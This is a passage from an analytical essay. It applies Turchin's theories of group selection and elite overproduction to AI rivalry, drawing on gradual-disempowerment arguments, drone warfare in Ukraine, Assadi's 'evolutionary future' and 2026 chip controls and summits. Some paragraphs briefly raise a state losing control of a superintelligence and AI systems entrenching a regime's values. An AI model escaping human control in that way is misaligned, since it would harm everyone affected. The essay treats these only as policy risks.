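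These writers all assume that a state treats people better when it needs them. There is some support for this. Kulveit and colleagues cite South Korea and Taiwan, where autocrats invested in education and democracy followed about two generations later. But a state can also get what it needs by force. Under Stalin, the Soviet Union needed tens of millions of soldiers and workers and treated them appallingly. The political scientist Agustina Paglayan, whose 2022 article Kulveit and colleagues cite in support, argues that states often built primary schools after episodes of mass violence to teach obedience. Needing its people seems to limit how badly a state can treat them, but sometimes not by much.

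In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) is more concerned with elites at home. He describes a tail risk, an unlikely but extreme outcome, in which governments anxious about foreign rivals give AI companies their own legal regime. The companies absorb much of the economy, merge into the security state, and gain the power to punish a whole country by cutting off its access to AI. Once neither production nor military power depends on population size, elites have a reason to undo public education and other twentieth-century reforms, and no reason to fund a universal basic income. Meanwhile, people who can't compete with AI stop learning difficult skills, which makes them even easier to replace.

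This would remove a protection that Turchin's theory relies on, the fear of rivals that restrains elites from plundering their own society. In Carvalho's scenario, elites could plunder it even with rivals at the border, because the damage would no longer weaken the army. Carvalho doesn't make this comparison with Turchin himself. As one remedy, he wants advanced countries outside the United States to develop their own AI, to preserve the balance of power. That might stop one state from dominating the rest, but it would also keep up the rivalry that, in the model by MacInnes and colleagues, forces states into harsher forms.

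### Drones and mass armies

The part of the argument closest to Turchin's theory is about soldiers, and the economist Noah Smith thinks they are becoming obsolete. He writes in Noahpinion's *The future of war is the future of society* (2025) that the dominant warrior in 1400 was a horse archer who had trained all his life. Later, a farmer with a gun and two weeks' training could shoot him off his horse. Smith predicted in 2013 that autonomous drones would similarly displace soldiers with guns.

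The war in Ukraine supports much of this. Smith quotes the military analyst Michael Kofman, who reports that drones cause most daily casualties and that drones and artillery together cover a zone within 20 to 25 kilometres of the forward troops. Very few Ukrainian infantry remain at the front, and in many brigades the casualties have shifted towards drone operators and supply crews. Many people are still in danger, including pilots, who have to stay fairly near the front. Because jamming can cut their radio link, some pilots steer their drones through long spools of fibre-optic cable. So far drones have changed what soldiers do more than how many are needed, but Smith expects AI to remove the pilots as well.

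Smith draws a different lesson from this than Kulveit and colleagues do. He thinks war will depend more on capital and technical knowledge, and that democracies must reorganise to keep up while preserving what is best in them. He draws on Paul Kennedy and Charles Tilly, who argued that the need to pay for wars built the modern state, rather than on Turchin. But he worries that China's control of the internet may be the only way to hold a modern country together. If he is right, a state with that kind of control would be a candidate for the strong and unpleasant form of state in the model.

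It isn't obvious whether AI weapons are more like bronze or iron. Small drones are cheap enough for almost any army or militia, which should spread power, but the advanced chips, data centres and factories behind a large autonomous force are scarce, which should concentrate it. Smith's history also suggests that the social effects could be slow to appear. Steppe peoples had most of the Mongols' weapons about a thousand years before Genghis Khan reorganised the tribes and began his conquests.

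### Can a state do without its people?

The claim that people will become dispensable is the weakest step in the argument, though AI agents have become much better at paid computer work in the past year. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) tested AI agents on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and counted how often their work was at least as good as a professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that its model Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at a high-effort setting, about twice the score of Claude Opus 5.5 or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

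The increase from one project in forty to two in five within about a year makes it hard to argue that AI will only ever help professionals with the easy parts of their work. But the agent still fell short on most projects, and the index leaves out much of the work a state needs. It covers only work that one person can do at a computer and then hand over. It excludes projects that depend on teamwork or continuing contact with a client, as well as all physical work, such as nursing, plumbing and defending a trench. Drago and Laine themselves expect limits in robotics to delay the transformation of the physical world.

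A better test would be whether economies still pay people for their work. Kulveit and colleagues note that labour's share of American GDP has stayed at around 60% for over a century, through tractors, assembly lines and computers. If people were becoming dispensable, that share should eventually collapse. But wages might give no warning. In one simplified model they present, wages rise early in automation, then crash before machines can do every task.

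The balance of power can change before a state has replaced everyone. An oil state still needs engineers and guards, and looks after them. An AI state might need willing cooperation from a few hundred thousand technicians, officers and officials, and care little about anyone else. Turchin's remark about cohesion among elites would apply very well to such a state, because the people at the top could cooperate closely while treating most of the population as a burden.

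### Institutions, abundance and the choice of technology

One reason to doubt the conclusion is that institutions outlast the conditions that produced them. Norway was a settled democracy before it struck oil in 1969, and it has remained one. Rich democracies also spend heavily on pensioners, most of whom neither work nor fight. But pensioners vote, and workers expect to become pensioners, so pensioners are safer than a group that nobody in power expects to join. Drago and Laine accept that institutions have a lot of inertia but think incentives outweigh this inertia in the long run. The evidence they take from Morris concerns changes as large as the adoption of farming, which took many centuries, so it gives little idea of whether democratic habits would last ten years or two hundred.

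Abundance seems to me the better reply.

Consumer spending is now about 70% of American GDP. If AI made the economy a hundred times larger, the same consumption would be 0.7% of it. In the worked example, a harsh AI state that gave up half a point of strength to keep its people comfortable would still score 14.5 and survive. Duvenaud concedes that people may live well without power for a long time, and says he has no conclusive explanation of why they couldn't keep collecting a small share forever. He worries that after enough growth, land or energy will become scarce again, and using it to keep people alive will start to look wasteful. Abundance also protects people's comfort better than it protects their freedom, because feeding them may cost a rich state almost nothing, but letting them organise against it could weaken it a great deal.

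Drago and Laine put more hope in choosing which technologies to build, an approach known as differential technological development. They want tools that keep ordinary people economically useful and make power harder to concentrate. In the worked example, this would mean raising the kinder AI state's strength from 12 to 14, enough for it to survive under the same rules of competition.

Dafoe takes the idea seriously but doubts that it is easy. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he says that someone has to find two workable paths, foresee where each leads, and push the better one before the market would have done so anyway. For example, researchers worried about safety helped develop the technique of training AI on human feedback, but he suggests that it might have arrived without them about two years later, because companies needed assistants that did what users asked.

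## Would rivalry over AI widen cooperation or break it?

A state that turns down a harsh but powerful use of AI on its own takes a risk, because its rivals may still use it. Rivals could remove that risk by agreeing on limits. Whether they can agree depends partly on how far cooperation spreads, and Turchin's theory isn't encouraging about that.

### Blocs or humanity

*Ultrasociety* describes people cooperating in larger and larger groups, from bands to tribes to kingdoms to empires, but always with outsiders to fight. This suggests that an AI contest between the United States and China would strengthen cooperation within each country, and perhaps among its allies, but not between the two. Humanity as a whole has no rival, so selection between groups can't favour unity at that level. This is an inference from the book, which is older than today's AI race.

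Some practical proposals also prioritize cooperation within a bloc. In *AIpocalypse Now*, the historian Ferguson (2026) quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who wants companies in democratic countries to adopt common safety standards and to coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible".

A bloc of governments would be a more limited kind of cooperation than the one Turchin explains. The empires that held off the horse archers needed millions of people to pay taxes and serve. An alliance over AI might need only some officials, a few chip makers and the companies that train the models. It could hold together even as ordinary people in the member countries came to trust one another less.

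In *Why a World State Is Inevitable*, the political scientist Wendt (2003) expects conflict to eventually unite everyone in a world state, which he defines as a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. He guesses that one will emerge within a hundred years, though he says his argument does not depend on the date.

Two things drive the process. With no government above them, states develop more and more destructive weapons, until they can't tolerate the damage a war would do. Individuals and states also struggle for recognition, which means being accepted by others as having a standing of their own, and Wendt thinks this struggle can't end while there is no authority over states. He expects the world to pass from a system of states to a society of states, a world society, collective security and finally a world state, with each stage responding to the instabilities of the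 one before. Kant and Hegel also thought that conflict moved history forward, but neither expected a world state. Wendt says they couldn't foresee how much technology would increase the damage done by war and the size of a workable state.

Wendt's argument doesn't depend on selection, so it doesn't matter that humanity has no rival. He compares the process to an embryo growing into an adult, but we know how embryos develop because biologists have watched many of them, and nobody has watched a world state form. The nuclear age offers some evidence against his theory. Hydrogen bombs made war between great powers about as intolerable as war can be, yet more than seventy years later separate states still rely on deterrence, and the firmest promises of mutual defence are within alliances such as NATO. Wendt accepts that the process may stall for long periods, which protects the theory from this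 objection but also makes it hard to test.

AI could strengthen or weaken the pressure Wendt describes. Deadlier weapons would strengthen it. But if machines do more of the fighting, a government may find war easier to tolerate, at least until enemy machines attack its cities.

### One contest instead of thousands

Turchin's evidence comes from hundreds of polities over thousands of years. Selection favours a trait only on average, so it requires many groups, repeated contests and survivors who pass the successful trait on. Competition over AI has few contestants. Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers, limited only by money and physical constraints.

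Suppose the more cooperative of two societies wins a war 60% of the time. Over a hundred such wars, the more cooperative side has about a 97% chance of winning more than half, but it still has a 40% chance of losing any single war. Turchin could therefore be entirely right about the last ten thousand years, and his theory would still be little help in predicting who comes out ahead over the next decade.

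Selection also can't make societies better at avoiding a disaster that strikes all of them at once. When a tribe neglected its defences and died out, its more careful neighbours lived on. But if one state builds a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, and loses control of it, careful states may perish along with the careless one. If everybody dies, no group gains an advantage from its cooperators, so the strength of between-group selection is zero.

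Racing makes this disaster more likely. A state that expects the winner to take everything has a reason to skip a safety test that would set it back a month, and so does its rival. The same expectation makes war more likely. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that rivals would sabotage a state's bid for AI dominance, and might even attack its data centres, rather than let it succeed. It proposes using the threat of sabotage as a deterrent, much as nuclear powers deter one another. The enormous prize that some people see as a reason to race also gives the other side a reason to strike first.

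If neither disaster happens, one state might win outright. That would end the competition that, on Turchin's account, restrains elites. The old empires decayed after they ran out of serious rivals, and others eventually replaced them. An empire with advanced AI could be much harder to replace. Assadi points out in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that human values change partly because people die and their successors disagree with them. AI systems need not age, their owners can copy them, and it may be possible to reset them if their goals drift. A regime that left law enforcement to such systems might keep its values indefinitely, even if they were bad. The winner's character at the time of its victory could then matter more than all the selection that came before.

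### Three ways out of competition

Assadi, who wrote the paper at the Center for the Governance of AI, worries mainly about the opposite danger, that competition never ends. In what he calls an evolutionary future, competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. His historical example is farming. Farmers got more food from the same land than foragers did, so farming societies had more people and tended to win fights over territory. Foragers had to move away, die or take up farming. Turchin credits competition between groups with making people cooperate, but in this case it also left early farmers more malnourished and diseased than the foragers they displaced.

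Countries today still keep many costly habits. Assadi gives the example of governments that restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. But he thinks the present may be unusual, because technology has changed too quickly for selection to sort out which institutions work best at any given level of technology. If technology eventually stops advancing, selection could catch up.

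Assadi also expects growth in income per person to stop someday, if there is a limit to the wealth that a fixed stock of resources can yield. Population growth might then bring people back to subsistence. If so, the argument that an immensely rich AI state could always spare something for its citizens may not hold. The state could do so for a while, but digital minds that copy themselves at will might use up the surplus much faster than human families ever did.

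Three things could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination among many states, or a strong advantage for defence over attack. If competition always decides the outcome when all three are missing, then

*P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defensive advantage),*

where the second and third probabilities assume that the earlier remedies have failed. Assadi doesn't argue for any particular numbers. Someone who gives each remedy a 30% chance gets 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, so the chance of an evolutionary future is at least 34%. To get that minimum below 5%, each remedy would need a chance of about 63%, which is a lot of confidence to have in a world government.

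AI might help to create a world government, most obviously by giving one country a large enough lead to conquer or intimidate the rest. AI systems could then do much of the policing. But a world government that arose this way would amount to one country winning outright. Assadi notes that under a world government leaders would choose the future, which is not the same as humanity choosing it.

Coordination would preserve more than one centre of power, but it requires rivals to believe one another. Each side knows things the other doesn't, and neither can easily bind itself to keep a promise. Assadi suggests that advanced lie detection might help, if it is possible. A large data centre is hard to hide, but inspectors can't see from outside what it is computing.

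Many Americans think it is pointless to try to slow AI down. In *How China Thinks About AI* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson says he often hears that America must slow AI down before it escapes human control, but that it can't unless China slows down too, and China won't. The people who tell him this often admit first that they are not experts on China. Their argument resembles Turchin's cooperator's dilemma, in which one recruit among millions changes nothing by staying at home. But AI has only two main players, so each one's choice matters a great deal to the other, and each can respond to the other's restraint by holding back too.

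Fear of AI itself might give the United States and China a reason to cooperate. Steven Kelly of the Institute for Security and Technology, who made this case in Shanghai and Beijing, argues in *Ahead of Beijing* that AI poses risks neither country can manage alone, and that working together on them is a strategic choice, not a concession.

An AI that nobody controlled would be fairly close to the alien attack that Turchin said might unite humanity. But selection can't have prepared humanity for such an enemy, since no earlier humanity met one and survived. Governments would have to see the threat coming and act before it arrived, as they have occasionally done. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they phased out nearly all the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, though it helped that industry could sell substitutes.

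A strong defensive advantage would let each society ignore the others' armies. Drones in Ukraine seem to be a step in that direction, because they make it very dangerous to advance across open ground. But a country that no army can invade can still fall behind in wealth, and its leaders might copy a harsher rival for that reason alone. Safety from invasion also makes it easier for rulers to govern as they please. Nuclear weapons protect North Korea from conquest about as well as anything could, and its rulers run one of the poorest and most oppressive states in the world.

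Turchin and Assadi see relief from competition differently. Assadi thinks it would let people choose their future, though he leaves open how bad an unchosen future would be. Turchin worries about what elites choose once nothing threatens them. Their views overlap on competition that people set up on purpose, as when businesses compete for customers or politicians for votes. Assadi doesn't object to it, and Turchin's peaceful competition between societies would be an example. But somebody would have to keep that competition peaceful, which again requires coordination or a world government.

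### Turchin on AI and the elites

In *When A.I. Comes for the Elites*, Turchin bases his argument about AI on elite overproduction and doesn't discuss rivalry between states or multilevel selection. He starts with horses, whose number in the United States fell from 21 million to 3 million between 1900 and 1960 as cars and tractors took over. The decline had no political effect because horses have no social power, by which Turchin means the capacity to organise.

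Working men without degrees have done better than the horses, but their real wages have stagnated since the late 1970s. Turchin blames their loss of bargaining power more than technology. He doesn't expect them to start a revolution because he thinks they would need leaders from a "counter-elite", people who wanted elite positions and failed to get them. He thinks AI is dangerous because it threatens people with advanced degrees, who have the skills and connections to lead.

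Turchin worries most about lawyers. Robespierre, Lenin and Castro all had legal training. The United States had 1.5 lawyers per thousand people in 1970 and 4 by 2010. About a quarter of law graduates' reported starting salaries cluster around $190,000 and about half around $60,000, with almost nothing in between, and many graduates owe $160,000 or more. Turchin cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could automate 44% of legal work. In his interview with Walker, he said there were already three law graduates for every position and would soon be six. The forecast depends on firms cutting jobs in proportion to the work AI can do, but cheaper legal advice might also bring in more clients.

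Turchin expects a shock lasting perhaps a decade. He says many past societies got into this predicament, and it usually led to revolution, civil war or both. He hopes he is wrong. An article in Small Wars Journal (2025) applies the same theory to artificial general intelligence (AI that can do nearly all human work) and warns that the political effects could be catastrophic for the United States.

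So far the economic part of the forecast has little support. In June 2026 Ferguson wrote that the unemployment people feared had not yet appeared and might never. A reader of Turchin's essay objected that America has neither a large cohort of angry young people nor a revolutionary story about a better future. Turchin agreed about the young, whose numbers peaked in the late 2010s, but said that a large young cohort was not the most important cause of instability. The missing story seems the more serious problem, because without one, thousands of indebted lawyers might each hate the system for a different reason.

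In *How Do Societies End “End Times”?*, Turchin (2025) describes two themes in his research: how societies grew so large, and why large societies periodically fall into crisis. Multilevel selection is part of the first theme, and elite overproduction is part of the second. He has since published *China and AGI* (1 November 2026), but he describes it on his website only as a report on a trip to Chongqing, which is too little to tell whether he connects the two themes in it.

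Turchin's account of monogamy connects a state's internal peace to its competition with other states. Polygamous elites produce heirs much faster than monogamous ones, so their states have shorter periods of internal peace. Turchin told Walker that monogamy spread through cultural selection, and that leaders in countries such as Turkey and Japan probably adopted it because they saw that it made a society more cohesive and better able to compete. By the same reasoning, a country that found something useful for its law graduates to do would have an advantage over a rival that turned them into revolutionaries. This extension to AI is an inference, but it suggests that competition between states could favor governments that handle automation well.

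All this assumes that frustrated elites can still threaten a government. If machines replace soldiers and police, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, there will be nobody left to defect to the rebels, and the lawyers may be replaced too, with no way to resist. For the next few years, while governments still depend on human police, Turchin's scenario is the more plausible of the two.

### What governments did in November 2026

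On 19 November 2026 the United States began requiring licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, November 2026). Chinese companies had been using such centres abroad to access chips they couldn't import.

Any theory of rivalry would predict chip controls. Britain restricted exports of textile machinery in the early nineteenth century for much the same reason. Turchin's theory also implies that, over time, pressure from a rival makes people within each state cooperate more, and that states where this doesn't happen fall behind. Chip controls show how badly a government wants to win, but they don't show that Americans have become more willing to trust one another or to share what AI produces.

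On the day the rule took effect, President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen. The LessWrong writer jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that Trump said the next day that the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. According to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, they also agreed to keep people involved in military decisions. The Chinese government's account of the talks is brief and adds little. Even so, AI seems to have moved up the agenda since the leaders' May summit, which dealt mainly with trade, according to the Maxwell School's *Yingyi Ma Cited in TIME Article on the Trump-Xi Summit and AI* (2026).

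Turchin's logic gives no particular reason to expect guardrails between rivals, but more ordinary theories of rivalry do. Enemies often limit weapons they both fear, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1972 when they capped their missile defences. Wendt could also count the talks as an early response to more dangerous technology. The promise is too vague to show which explanation is right.

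A stronger sign would be evidence that each government fears AI itself, not just the other's AI. An article in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, gave a hint of this a few days before the meeting. It warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. But jacquesthibs notes that the article doesn't call for slowing down, and that some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

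Six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November, alongside ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft (The Next Web, November 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*). The American government did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta. This fits the idea of competing blocs rather badly, since on that idea American allies should gather round the United States against their common rival. But it is weak evidence of how the signatories would behave under real pressure, because they promised only outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, with no deadlines or common limits on risk.
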